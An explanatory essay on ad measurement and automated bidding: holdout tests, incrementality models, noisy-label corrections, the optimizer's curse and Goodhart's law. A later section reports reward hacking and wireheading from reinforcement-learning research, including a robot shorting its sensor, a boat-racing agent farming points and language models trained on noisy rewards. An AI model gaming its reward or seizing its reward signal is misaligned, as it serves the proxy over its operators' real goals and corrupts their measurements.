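Google judged Chrome's replacement reports by how closely they matched counts made with cookies. But even a perfect count of people who bought after an ad includes some who would have bought anyway. *Predicted Incrementality by Experimentation (PIE) for Ad Measurement* (Gordon, Moakler and Zettelmeyer, 2026) reports on Facebook's experiments from late 2019 and early 2020, before Apple's prompt, when tracking was at its best. The number of conversions within seven days of a click was about a third higher than the number the ads caused.

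### Buyers who needed no persuading

The easiest buyers for a bidder to predict are often people who have already decided to buy. A purchase from the same shop every spring, or a pair of shoes left in an online cart last night, is strong evidence of a coming sale. It is much harder to predict whether an ad would change someone's mind, because there is no record of what the same person would have done without it.

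In the earlier example, a regular customer of the shoe shop had a 10% chance of buying after a click and a 9% chance without the ad. A newcomer's chances were 3% and 0.5%. Suppose the shop buys 2,000 clicks at $1 each.

| Clicks bought | Attributed sales | Incremental sales | Cost per attributed sale | Cost per incremental sale |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1,000 from regulars, 1,000 from newcomers | 130 | 35 | $15 | $57 |
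| 2,000 from regulars | 200 | 20 | $10 | $100 |

A bidder rewarded for attributed sales will shift spending to regular customers. The reported cost per sale falls by a third, while the shop loses 15 of the 35 sales that its ads had been adding. More tracking data could make this worse by helping the bidder recognize regulars.

Gordon and colleagues found that the ratio of click-based counts to incremental conversions varied by industry, from 1.2 in e-commerce to 1.5 in retail and 2 in travel. The counts include people who would have bought anyway and leave out people who bought because of an ad they never clicked, so each ratio combines both errors. The researchers also expect click counts to be less reliable for search ads, since someone who searches for a product may already intend to buy it.

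In its paper on 307 studies, Meta found that attribution undervalued its ads. The two findings may be compatible if Meta used attribution rules that give other companies' ads more of the credit. Attributed purchases are still a better goal than clicks, as Wernerfelt and colleagues found using the holdouts in Meta's click experiment.

### What a holdout can measure

Meta offers advertisers holdout tests under the name Conversion Lift. The result is usually a percentage:

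lift = (purchase rate with the ad − purchase rate without it) / purchase rate without it

Suppose the shoe shop tests its ads on a million people and holds out 100,000 of them. In the holdout, 1,000 people buy, which would be 9,000 in a group nine times as large. Among the 900,000 people eligible to see the ads, 9,450 buy. The ads therefore added 450 buyers, a lift of 5%.

The comparison has to include everyone who was eligible, even people who never saw the ad. People who saw it probably use Facebook more and may also shop online more, so comparing only them with the holdout would undo the random assignment. To get the effect on people who saw the ad, Meta divides the difference in purchase rates by the share of eligible people who saw it.

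Holdout tests still work despite much of the signal loss because Meta needs to know only which group each buyer belongs to, not which click led to the purchase. If Meta misses 40% of purchases in each group, the counts fall to 5,670 and 600, and the lift is still 5%. The estimated number of extra buyers falls to 270, but the shop can correct this if it knows what share of its sales Meta misses.

Unequal tracking is a bigger problem. Clicking the shop's ad can leave a code that later helps Meta recognize the buyer, but people in the holdout aren't shown the ad. If Meta sees 63% of purchases among people eligible for the ad but 60% in the holdout, a true lift of 5% appears to be 10%.

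Even with complete records, chance makes the measured lift imprecise. The count of 1,000 buyers in the holdout will typically be off by about 32, and scaling up to the larger group multiplies that error by nine. The 95% confidence interval for the shop's lift runs from about −2% to 12%, so this test of a million people can't show whether the ads worked. With 40% of purchases unseen, the interval widens to between −4% and 14%.

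Real tests are often larger, but their results can still be inconclusive. *Close Enough?* (Gordon, Moakler and Zettelmeyer, 2022) studied experiments with a median of 7.4 million people and a length of 30 days. For purchases and other late-stage actions, such as completing a registration, about 40% of the results were statistically indistinguishable from zero. A month-long test is also slow for a bidder that retrains every hour, and it gives only one result for the whole group.

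Meta doesn't charge advertisers extra for these tests. When the runner-up's ad takes the slot, Meta absorbs the difference in price. The advertiser's main cost is lost sales. In the shoe shop's test, the ads would have brought in about 50 more buyers if the holdout had seen them. An advertiser under pressure to reach as many people as possible may not want to give up those sales.

Random assignment also doesn't prevent counting mistakes. In November 2020, Facebook disclosed that for about a year a bug had given advertisers incorrect conversion figures from its experiments. Gordon and colleagues avoided the bug by taking their data from an earlier stage of Facebook's system.

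### Five thousand facts about each person

Gordon and colleagues tested whether an advertiser with enough data could do without a holdout by comparing people who saw an ad with similar people who didn't. They used 663 US experiments, each with at least a million people eligible for the ads, which measured 1,673 outcomes in total. For each outcome, they set the holdout aside, estimated the lift from the remaining people, and compared the estimate with the experiment's result.

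The researchers had more than 5,000 facts about each person, including age, devices, interests, recent activity and past conversions. They also had Facebook's prediction of how likely the person was to convert. Few advertisers or outside measurement companies have had data this rich. The experiments began more than a year before Apple introduced its tracking prompt.

The researchers tried two methods. Propensity score matching estimates each person's chance of seeing the ad, then compares people who saw it with people who didn't but had a similar chance. Double machine learning also predicts whether each person will convert, and uses both predictions to adjust the comparison. The table shows the median results.

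| Outcome | Lift in the experiments | Estimate from matching | Estimate from double machine learning | Typical error of double machine learning |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Early, such as viewing a page | 29% | 173% | 83% | 115 points |
| Middle, such as adding to a cart | 18% | 176% | 58% | 103 points |
| Late, such as a purchase | 5% | 64% | 24% | 57 points |

Most of the errors made ads look more effective than they were. In one group of late-stage results, the experiments found a median lift of 0.2%, but the median estimate from double machine learning was 29%, so an advertiser using it would have kept paying for ads that did almost nothing.

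Many other estimates were too low, so advertisers couldn't correct the errors by dividing every estimate by five. In another group, the experiments found a median lift of 3.7%, but a quarter of the estimates for that group were below −62% and a quarter were above 41%.

Both methods usually came closer to the truth than a raw comparison of people who saw the ad with people who didn't. They were also more accurate for ads aimed at new customers than for remarketing, perhaps because people who have already visited a shop are more likely to buy without another ad.

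Gordon and colleagues blame missing data more than the methods. Whether someone sees an ad depends on when they open the app, which other advertisers are bidding, and what Facebook predicts about them at that moment. Facebook didn't keep all of these details for every auction, and storing them would have been very expensive. Without them, the researchers couldn't fully separate the ad's effect from the factors that determined who saw it.

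The study didn't test the attributed sales that bidders learn from, so the errors it found don't translate directly into bidding errors. But its results suggest that restoring all the lost tracking data would not be enough to show which sales an ad caused.

### Predicting an experiment that nobody ran

In their 2026 paper, Gordon and colleagues use past experiments to estimate the results of campaigns that had no holdout. They draw on 998 Meta experiments with 2,226 measured outcomes, including the experiments from their earlier study. They predict the number of incremental conversions per dollar, using the values from the experiments as the target.

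The model predicts it from the campaign's settings, such as audience, bidding strategy and budget. It also uses results available for any finished campaign: how many people saw the ads, how many converted, and how many converted soon after a click. The model is a random forest, which averages the predictions of many decision trees.

Biased click-based counts can still be useful because the model can estimate how large the bias usually is. If these counts are typically twice the true number in travel and 1.2 times the true number in e-commerce, a count of 100 suggests about 50 incremental conversions for a travel company and 83 for an online shop.

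The researchers measured accuracy on campaigns that the model hadn't seen:

R² = 1 − (squared error of the predictions / squared error from always predicting the average)

A perfect model scores 1, and one that does no better than predicting the average scores 0. The score gives more weight to expensive campaigns. Using click-based counts directly scored 0.19, a model with only the campaign settings scored 0.35, and the full model scored 0.88. These scores may be slightly too high because the inputs and the target partly come from the same people's purchases, but the researchers expect the effect to be small in such large experiments.

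The model's predictions also led to better decisions for an advertiser who keeps a campaign only if it brings in more incremental conversions per dollar than the median for similar campaigns. For late-stage outcomes, click-based counts led to the wrong decision about 19% of the time, compared with about 12% for the model. Most of the mistakes from click-based counts were keeping campaigns that should have been dropped.

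The model was less accurate when a campaign was unlike those in the library. The table compares its scores with and without similar campaigns in the training data.

| Campaigns to predict | R² with similar campaigns | R² without them |
|---|---|---|
| From advertisers new to the library | 0.87 | 0.72 |
| Aimed at new customers | 0.81 | 0.80 |
| From 2020, after training on 2019 | 0.81 | 0.60 |
| From travel companies | 0.81 | 0.56 |
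| From small advertisers | 0.86 | 0.30 |

The score for small advertisers is uncertain because the library had only 55 results from them. The drop between 2019 and 2020 is more worrying. All the experiments began between November 2019 and March 2020, so the model lost much of its accuracy within a few months, perhaps because people shop differently after the holidays.

Apple's prompt would have been a much larger change. Suppose a model has learned that 100 click-based conversions usually mean 75 incremental ones. If people then refuse tracking and 40 of every 100 click-based conversions disappear from the records, the model will predict 45 incremental conversions instead of 75, even though the ads work as well as before. The model could learn the new relationship from new experiments, but it would need many of them. It scored 0.37 when trained on 50 experimental results and 0.72 when trained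 on 400.

### When the optimizer chooses who sees each ad

Advertisers also run experiments to choose between two ads. Meta's A/B tests randomly divide people into two groups, one for each ad, with no holdout. But the optimizer still decides who in each group sees the ad, and it may choose different kinds of people for each ad.

Suppose the shoe shop tests a discount ad against an ad that introduces the brand, and either ad would have the same effect on any given person. The optimizer expects regulars to like the discount, so they account for 80% of the clicks on that ad and 20% of the clicks on the other. Using the chances from the earlier example, 1,000 clicks on each ad give these results:

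| Ad | Attributed sales | Incremental sales |
|---|---|---|
| Discount | 86 | 13 |
| Introduction | 44 | 22 |

The discount ad appears almost twice as good, but the whole difference comes from the audience. If the shop keeps the discount ad, it gives up the campaign that was adding more sales.

In *Characterizing and Minimizing Divergent Delivery in Meta Advertising Experiments*, Burtch, Moakler and colleagues (2025) measured how often the audiences differ. They compared the groups in 181,890 A/B tests on age, gender, activity and other characteristics, including 72 numbers that Meta uses to summarize each person for ad targeting. In 22% of these comparisons, the groups' averages differed by more than a fifth of a standard deviation, a common threshold for a meaningful difference. Small tests can produce gaps that large by chance, but a quarter of the comparisons were statistically significant,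 compared with the roughly 5% expected by chance.

In 3,204 holdout tests, by contrast, only 0.16% of the comparisons exceeded the threshold. The optimizer treats people in the holdout as if they could see the ad, and Meta swaps in the runner-up's ad only at the last step, so the optimizer cannot choose a different audience for each group.

The imbalance was greater when the advertiser's goal called for more selective delivery. Among A/B tests that used the same audience, budget and bidding settings for both ads, 14.4% of comparisons exceeded the threshold when the goal was conversions, compared with 5.1% when the goal was awareness, which mostly means reaching as many people as possible. The researchers found almost no imbalance in 20 tests with even stricter settings, but advertisers rarely run tests that way.

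Burtch and colleagues, most of whom work for Meta, argue that the imbalance is intentional and useful, because an advertiser usually wants to know how an ad will perform with the audience that Meta's optimizer will find for it. This is a fair defense for an advertiser who is choosing between whole campaigns rather than trying to learn which message persuades people. But Meta's A/B tests count only attributed conversions, so even an advertiser choosing between campaigns can pick the one that adds fewer sales.

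### Bidding on incremental conversions

Meta now lets some advertisers optimize directly for incremental conversions, a feature it calls incremental attribution. Advertisers choose "Incremental Conversions" as the performance goal when they set up a campaign, according to *Beyond Last Click* by the advertising agency Logical Position. Haus' *Meta Is Changing Its Attribution Settings* points out that attribution settings affect the signal Meta uses to decide who sees an ad, as well as the numbers in the advertiser's report. Haus sells ad measurement, so it benefits from advertisers' interest in attribution.

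Gordon and colleagues say that Meta developed its feature independently, using an approach similar to theirs and a large set of past experiments. Amazon uses a version of their model to adjust how it credits sales to ads. Moakler works for Meta, and the other two researchers also hold positions at Amazon.

In Meta's *Fourth Quarter 2025 Results Conference Call* (2026), chief financial officer Susan Li told investors the latest version of incremental attribution was producing 24% more incremental conversions than the standard setting. She added that the feature had reached an annual revenue rate of several billion dollars within seven months of its launch. That is a small part of Meta's business, which took in $58.1 billion from ads in that quarter alone.

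Li didn't explain how Meta measured the 24%. It could come from randomized comparisons with holdouts, or from the same kind of model that the feature uses to choose ads. If Meta used that kind of model, the same mistake could send ads to the wrong people and make the results look good.

Evidence from outside Meta is weaker. *We Tested Meta's New Incremental Attribution Setting on 1M in Ad Spend*, by the agency Seer Interactive, describes 13% of conversions as non-incremental. That figure appears to come from Meta's setting itself, in which case it doesn't show that the setting classified conversions correctly. A better test would randomly divide a campaign's audience between the standard and incremental settings, with a holdout for each, as Wernerfelt and colleagues did for purchases and clicks.

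Meta's other claims about its ads are harder to connect to incremental sales. In the *Second Quarter 2026 Results Conference Call* (2026), Li credited better models with a 15.7% rise in conversions on Facebook but didn't say how many of those conversions would have happened anyway.

Bidding for incremental sales also requires more detail than a campaign-wide correction provides. In the shoe shop's mixed campaign, 35 of the 130 attributed sales (27%) were incremental. The table shows the effect of multiplying every bid by 27%.

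| Customer | Bid for attributed sales | Bid with the campaign's correction | Right bid for incremental sales |
|---|---|---|---|
| Regular | $4.00 | $1.08 | $0.40 |
| Newcomer | $1.20 | $0.32 | $1.00 |

The correction lowers spending, but the bidder still favors regulars. To rank customers differently, it has to estimate how much the ad affects each kind of customer. One approach, called uplift modeling, compares similar people inside and outside the holdout, such as regulars with regulars, but the estimates are less certain for smaller groups. In the test on a million people, the uncertainty in the lift was about 7 percentage points in either direction. If the shop divided those people into ten equal groups with similar purchase rates, the uncertainty would be about 22 points for each group.

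Meta can pool many experiments to reduce this uncertainty, but it will need new ones as bidding changes. If advertisers switch to incremental bidding, their ads will reach different people, and experiments on campaigns that sought attributed sales will become less relevant. Gordon and colleagues suggest that platforms continually run small experiments without advertisers having to set them up. Advertisers would lose some sales in each experiment, because the platform would have to withhold ads from people who might have responded to them.

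## What theory says about optimizing a noisy or estimated reward

Advertisers can't run an experiment for every bid, so automated bidders will keep learning from records that are partly wrong. Researchers in statistics and machine learning have studied this problem more generally. Their results help explain why some errors in ad data are easy to correct and others are not, and how an optimizer can make an error more harmful by acting on it.

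### Labels flipped at a known rate

Natarajan, Dhillon and colleagues (2013), in *Learning with Noisy Labels*, show that a model can learn from randomly wrong labels if its developers know how often each kind of error occurs. Let ρ₊ be the chance that a real sale goes unrecorded, and ρ₋ the chance that a non-sale is recorded as a sale.

Training a model means minimizing a loss, a number that measures how badly a prediction fits a label. Call it L(1) when the label is a sale and L(0) when it is not. The goal is to find corrected losses, L̃(1) and L̃(0), that equal the true ones on average:

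(1 − ρ₊) × L̃(1) + ρ₊ × L̃(0) = L(1)

ρ₋ × L̃(1) + (1 − ρ₋) × L̃(0) = L(0)

The first equation covers clicks that really led to a sale, and the second covers the rest. Solving the two together gives

L̃(1) = [(1 − ρ₋) × L(1) − ρ₊ × L(0)] / (1 − ρ₊ − ρ₋)

L̃(0) = [(1 − ρ₊) × L(0) − ρ₋ × L(1)] / (1 − ρ₊ − ρ₋)

The two rates must add up to less than 1. If they add up to exactly 1, the labels contain no information.

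Unseen sales are a special case in which ρ₋ is zero, as *Unbiased Loss Functions for Multilabel Classification with Missing Labels* (2021) points out. On phone A in the earlier example, the platform missed half the sales, so ρ₊ is one half. The corrected loss for a recorded sale is then 2 × L(1) − L(0), while the loss for every other click stays the same. Each recorded sale counts as two sales and cancels one false zero. If 10,000 clicks lead to 200 sales and the platform records 100 of them, the total is

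9,900 × L(0) + 100 × [2 × L(1) − L(0)] = 9,800 × L(0) + 200 × L(1)

This is the loss that complete records would have given. The model predicts a rate of 2%, and the bid returns to 80 cents.

The correction increases the random error. With complete records, the count of 200 sales is typically off by about 14. With half the sales missing, the count of 100 is off by about 10, and doubling it doubles the error to 20. The platform needs twice as many clicks to get back to the original accuracy, or four times as many if it sees only a quarter of the sales.

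In Natarajan and colleagues' analysis, the guarantee on the model's error weakens by a factor that grows with 1 / (1 − ρ₊ − ρ₋), which equals 5 when 40% of labels are wrong in each direction. In their tests on a heart dataset, the corrected method classified 83% of cases correctly with 20% of the labels wrong, but only 57% with 40% wrong.

The correction suits Chrome's reports because Google published how often the browser replaced a true result with a random one. Nobody publishes the share of sales that a platform can't record, and it can't be worked out from the labels. A recorded rate of 1% could mean that 1% of people buy and the platform records every sale, or that 2% buy and it records half.

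Natarajan and colleagues found that their methods still worked fairly well with somewhat inaccurate flip rates. But they tested classification, which only requires assigning each case to the correct class, while a bidder needs an accurate probability. If 60% of phone A's sales are missing and the platform corrects for 50%, it predicts a probability of 1.6% and bids 64 cents, which is 20% too low.

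The method also assumes that the flip rate is the same for every real sale. If the platform knows only that a quarter of all sales are missing, and corrects its predictions for both phones using that average, its prediction rises from 1% to 1.3% on phone A and from 2% to 2.7% on phone B. The platform still rates phone A half as highly as phone B. Separate flip rates for each phone would solve this, but the platform would have to learn them from a source other than the labels. Natarajan and colleagues leave to future work the case where error rates vary from one example to another.

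### The best of many estimates

Even an unbiased estimate becomes misleading when it is chosen because it is the highest. *The Optimizer's Curse* (Smith and Winkler, 2006) gave this problem its name. The highest of many noisy estimates probably belongs to an option that was both good and lucky, so that option will probably perform worse than estimated.

Suppose an advertiser divides its audience into 100 segments. All of them have a true conversion rate of 2%, and each has had 1,000 clicks. Chance alone makes a typical segment's measured rate wrong by √(0.02 × 0.98 / 1,000), or 0.44 percentage points. The highest of 100 draws from a bell curve is on average about 2.5 standard deviations above the middle, so the best segment appears to have a rate of

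2% + 2.5 × 0.44% ≈ 3.1%

Now suppose the platform sees only a quarter of the sales and multiplies each count by four. Every estimate is still unbiased, but the typical error doubles to 0.89 points, and the segment with the highest estimate appears to have a rate of 4.2%. With a target of $40 per sale, the bidder would offer $1.70 for a click worth 80 cents.

In Smith and Winkler's illustration with three options of equal value, the highest estimate exceeds the true value by 0.85 standard deviations on average. With 30 options, the excess is about 2 standard deviations, according to a textbook passage quoted in *The Optimizer’s Curse and How to Beat It*, a post on the forum LessWrong.

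The curse weakens as the options' true values get further apart, though less quickly than Smith and Winkler first reported. Their *Correction to: "The Optimizer's Curse"* (2007) corrects an error that a reader found in their simulation. When the true values are one standard deviation apart, the overstatement is 0.54 standard deviations instead of 0.22. When they are two standard deviations apart, it is 0.21 instead of 0.05.

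Their remedy is to pull each estimate toward the average before choosing. In the simplest version,

revised estimate = average + w × (estimate − average)

w = variance of true rates / (variance of true rates + variance of the errors)

In the 100-segment example, every segment has the same true rate, so w is zero and every revised estimate is 2%. The table shows a more realistic case, in which the true rates vary around 2% with a standard deviation of 0.5 percentage points.

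| | Every sale recorded | A quarter recorded, counts multiplied by four |
|---|---|---|
| Measured rate of the best-looking segment | 3.7% | 4.6% |
| w | 0.56 | 0.24 |
| Revised estimate | 2.9% | 2.6% |

On average, the revised estimate also equals the segment's true rate. The missing records therefore inflate the winner's measured rate and also make the bidder pick a worse segment (2.6% instead of 2.9%). Pulling estimates toward the average corrects the inflated rate but not the worse choice.

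The adjustment can also change which segment ranks first. Suppose one segment has a measured rate of 2.5% after 50,000 clicks and another has 3.5% after only 200. The adjustment barely changes the first estimate but lowers the second to 2.3%, because seven sales from 200 clicks are weak evidence.

*Breaking the Winner's Curse with Bayesian Hybrid Shrinkage* (Mudd et al., 2026) develops a version of this remedy for online experiments. In simulations and tests at Meta, the method had less bias than existing methods and gave more reliable uncertainty ranges. "Winner's curse" originally described auctions, in which the highest bidder tends to be the one who most overestimated the prize. An automated bidder faces the auction version of the problem as well, because it wins more often when its prediction is too high.

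The curse also affects claims about how well an optimizer works. Bastani, Bastani and McLaughlin (2026) examined 55 *Management Science* papers on data-driven decisions. All but two used a model fitted to data to estimate what a new policy would have achieved, a method known to give overoptimistic results. Meta's 24% figure for incremental attribution may be too optimistic for the same reason, if it came from the model that chose the ads.

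### Bids that allow for uncertainty

DenoiseBid, a method by Zhigalskii and colleagues, applies this remedy to bidding by replacing the predicted click and conversion rates in the bid formula with revised estimates. The revisions depend on how uncertain each prediction is and how much the true rates vary. DenoiseBid estimates that variation from past predictions with a form of deconvolution, the method that corrected for luck in Meta's click experiment.

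The researchers replayed auctions with known prices. Each campaign's budget was a fifth of the cost of winning every auction, and its limit on average cost per click was a fifth of the campaign's overall average. They ran 200 campaigns of 1,000 auctions each on simulated data, another 200 using real prices from the iPinYou dataset, and 334 using real prices and predictions from the BAT dataset. They then added random errors to the predictions.

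As the errors grew, a bidder that treated the predictions as accurate exceeded its cost limit and won fewer conversions. RobustBid, an earlier method designed to withstand unfavorable errors, stayed within the limit but gave up many conversions. DenoiseBid kept more of the conversions and almost always met the limit.

A fourth test used actual outcomes from 505 Criteo campaigns. The researchers made the predictions worse by training the model on as little as 0.1% of the data or by removing some of its 12 features. The better version of DenoiseBid significantly improved costs when the model was trained on 0.3%, 1% or 3% of the data, and significantly raised conversions when the model lacked its eight least useful features. Large platforms have far more data than these models were trained on, so DenoiseBid seems more relevant to new campaigns and small segments than to bidding in general.

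DenoiseBid would not help with phone A. In the Criteo test, it measured uncertainty by how much the predictions from several versions of a model varied. If the versions learn from records that omit half of phone A's sales, they will all predict a rate of 1%. DenoiseBid would then treat that figure as reliable and leave it almost unchanged.

### Rewards that are wrong in particular places

In the optimizer's curse, errors are due to chance, so more data reduces them. *Reinforcement Learning with a Corrupted Reward Channel* (Everitt, Krakovna and colleagues, 2017) studies errors that stay the same. In reinforcement learning, a program called an agent tries different actions and learns which ones bring the most reward. In one of the paper's examples, a cleaning robot discovers that it gets the maximum reward by standing in the shower, because this short-circuits its sensor. The sensor gives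 the same false reading each time the robot returns.

Their model has a set of states, such as the robot's possible locations, and a set of actions that move the agent between them. Each state s has a true reward between 0 and 1, but the agent sees only

observed reward in s = C_s(true reward in s)

C_s describes the error in that state. In most states it leaves the reward unchanged, but in the shower it turns any reward into 1. Everitt and colleagues judge an agent by its regret, which is how much less true reward it gets than an agent that knows everything about its environment.

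They first prove that no agent can do well in every world if the rewards can contain any kind of error. For every world, there is another in which the good and bad states are swapped and the errors make the agent see exactly the same rewards. The agent must behave the same way in both worlds, so it does badly in at least one of them. The two explanations of phone A's 1% rate are a small version of this problem.

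Limiting the errors to a few states doesn't guarantee good results either. Everitt and colleagues construct cases with at most two corrupted states and plenty of good ones, in which an agent that maximizes observed reward still gets nearly the worst possible result. A more careful agent, which treats the observed reward only as evidence about the true one, does about as badly because it can't tell which rewards are false.

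They also ran a simulation on a grid of 25 tiles. One tile had an observed reward of 1 but a true reward of 0, and one, two or four others had a true reward of 0.9. Each agent took a million steps. The table compares Q-learning, a standard method, with quantilization, which picks at random among the tiles whose observed reward is above a threshold. The ranges cover three thresholds.

| Good tiles | Q-learning, observed reward | Q-learning, true reward | Quantilization, observed reward | Quantilization, true reward |
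|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.92 | 0.01 | 0.84–0.98 | 0.05–0.38 |
| 2 | 0.92 | 0.03 | 0.93–0.94 | 0.50–0.62 |
| 4 | 0.92 | 0.01 | 0.92–0.93 | 0.67–0.77 |

Q-learning got stuck on the false tile. With four good tiles, the two methods had almost the same observed reward, so an observer who saw only that figure couldn't have told them apart.

Quantilization works because a random choice among five attractive tiles usually avoids the false one. If at most q of S states are corrupted, and high rewards are common enough, its average regret is at most

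1 − (1 − √(q / S))²

The limit rises from 0.06 when 0.1% of states are corrupted to 0.53 when 10% are. A bidder could imitate the method by choosing at random among the segments that look good. But errors in ad data often affect large groups, such as everyone who refused cookies or a shop's regular customers, so a random choice would often pick an affected segment.

The stronger remedy is to let the agent learn about a state without being in it. For example, the robot could ask a person in the kitchen whether standing in the shower is worth anything. Everitt and colleagues prove that an agent can learn all the true rewards if it can observe each state either from a state known to be free of errors or from more than 2q states when at most q are corrupted. The second condition guarantees that most of the observations are right.

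In advertising, a holdout comes closest to this kind of outside check, because it shows what people buy without the ad. It counts as error-free only if the platform tracks both groups equally well.

An advertiser without a holdout could compare several sources. If at most one is wrong, it needs three so that the majority is right, for example the platform's report, the advertiser's own orders and a survey that asks new customers how they found the business. The sources have to be independent. A platform's report and an agency's dashboard that rely on the same pixel would miss the same sales, so the majority would be wrong even if the third source were correct.

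### Goodhart's law

Under Goodhart's law, a measure of success tends to become less reliable once someone makes it a target. Everitt and colleagues suggest a moderate reading, in which a reward remains a good measure as long as the agent doesn't optimize it too hard. They give the example of a boat-racing game in which an agent learned to circle a lagoon and hit the same targets repeatedly, losing every race. Circling earned only about 20% more points than winning.

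AI safety researchers often distinguish four ways in which a proxy can fail. All four can happen in advertising.

| Variant | What goes wrong | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Regressional | Choosing the highest score also selects for lucky errors | The best of 100 equal segments appears to convert at 3.1% |
| Extremal | The proxy works in the normal range but not at the extremes | Most clicks show some interest, but the ad slots with the most clicks may get them by accident |
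| Causal | The proxy and the goal usually rise together, but raising the proxy doesn't raise the goal | A bidder gets more attributed sales by finding regular customers |
| Adversarial | Someone with other interests manipulates the proxy | Some advertisers reported page views as purchases because they thought Meta would favor them |

The regressional variant is the optimizer's curse. Collecting more data or adjusting estimates toward the average reduces it, but neither helps with the causal variant. When the shoe shop moved all its spending to regular customers, attributed sales rose and incremental sales fell, even though every sale in the records was real.

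A poor proxy can still be useful, as clicks were in Meta's experiment. But the experiment compared the two goals at only one level of optimization, so it doesn't show whether a better click model would have narrowed the gap, or widened it by finding more people who click but never buy.

### Language models trained on wrong rewards

Language models offer a way to test some of these ideas directly, because researchers can corrupt a reward on purpose and then measure the result with correct answers. In reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards, a model tries to solve a problem, such as a math question, and a program called a verifier checks the answer. The model typically gets a reward of 1 for a correct answer and 0 for a wrong one. If the verifier makes random mistakes,

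average reward for a right answer − average reward for a wrong answer = 1 − ρ₊ − ρ₋

When 40% of rewards are flipped in each direction, the gap between the average rewards for right and wrong answers shrinks from 1 to 0.2. This gap is the same quantity that Natarajan and colleagues divide by. Right answers still receive higher rewards on average, so we would expect the model to learn in the same direction, but more slowly.

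Early experiments partly supported this. According to *Mirage or Method?* (2025), Lv and colleagues and Shao and colleagues found that models already good at reasoning tolerated noisy rewards surprisingly well, while weaker models did not. The paper's own comparison of several kinds of reward showed the same pattern. Models tolerated noise better when their existing abilities suited the task, and correct rewards always produced the largest gains.

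This suggests another explanation for the early results. A model that can already solve many of the problems may need only a slight push to use that ability, and even a bad reward might provide one. If so, its improvement doesn't prove that it learned much from the reward.

*Mirage or Method?* also tested models that supplied their own rewards, for example by treating their most common answer to a question as correct. These rewards consistently worked less well than external ones. Modeled conversions carry a similar risk because a platform's bidder trains on the platform's own estimates, although the platform bases those estimates on other people's real purchases.

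*Noisy Data is Destructive to Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable Rewards* (2026) reports more harm. Performance was measurably worse with 20–30% noise, and no level appeared safe. On problems from AIME, a difficult math competition, training on entirely noisy data lowered accuracy by 11.4% compared with clean data. It also shortened the models' reasoning by about 30%, from 1,343 to 932 tokens (words or parts of words). With 50% noise, newer training algorithms all scored 3.1–7.3% below the basic algorithm trained on clean data.

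*An Imperfect Verifier is Good Enough* (2026) is more optimistic. Its results agree with a prediction by Rad and colleagues that noise may mainly slow learning as long as the rewards remain informative on balance. It also describes a disagreement over whether Alibaba's Qwen models can learn from incorrect rewards. Zhu and Kang replied in 2026 that noise does hurt performance.

The results may conflict because "noise" can mean different things. If a verifier's mistakes are random and independent on each attempt, they average out as the model makes more attempts. If the answer key is wrong for a question, the verifier rejects the right answer every time, and more attempts only reinforce the error. Such mistakes are systematic for each question even if they look random across the whole set.

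The correction for flipped labels also works on language models. *Noise-corrected GRPO* (2025) applies it to GRPO, a common training method that compares several answers to the same question. The researchers flipped rewards at known rates on sets of math problems and showed that the correction itself improved the results. One small model did slightly better with light noise and the correction than with perfect rewards, which may have been luck. For reward models with unknown error rates, the researchers estimated those rates from a separate set of answers.

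An ad platform can't easily copy that last step, because it has no correct answers to check against for people who refused tracking.

### How bidders differ from these agents

Everitt and colleagues also consider agents that take control of their own reward signal, which they call wireheading. An automated bidder can only bid, so it can't edit an advertiser's pixel or change a visitor's consent choice. Most bidders predict an outcome and put the prediction into a formula, without planning a series of actions or searching for ways to change how sales are recorded.

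But an agent can end up pursuing a false reward without planning to. The Q-learning agent stayed on the false tile simply because its readings there were high. In the same way, a bidder that overrates people who refused cookies can gradually shift toward buying their cheaper clicks.

The bid formula limits the damage. A bidder has to win each view at auction, whereas the Q-learning agent could spend nearly all its time on one tile without added penalty. The bidder also buys every view that seems worth the price, not just the best kind. When the shoe shop's model overestimated sales by 25%, the shop overpaid but still got most of the sales it was paying for.

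Bidders also collect their data unevenly, so random underestimates of a segment's value can last longer than overestimates. If luck makes a segment look too good, the bidder buys more clicks there and soon discovers the mistake. If the segment looks too bad, the bidder may stop winning its auctions and never find out.

Everitt and colleagues assume that the error in each state never changes, and leave errors that depend on the agent's actions as an open question. Bidding can produce such errors because changing bids also changes who sees the ads.

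Some bidders do use reinforcement learning, as Zhigalskii and colleagues note. A program that adjusts its bids over a whole day to maximize recorded conversions is closer to the agents in the theory. It could learn to spend at times or in places where the records overstate sales, even without a model that predicts those errors. But it couldn't alter the records, unlike the advertisers who reported page views as purchases.
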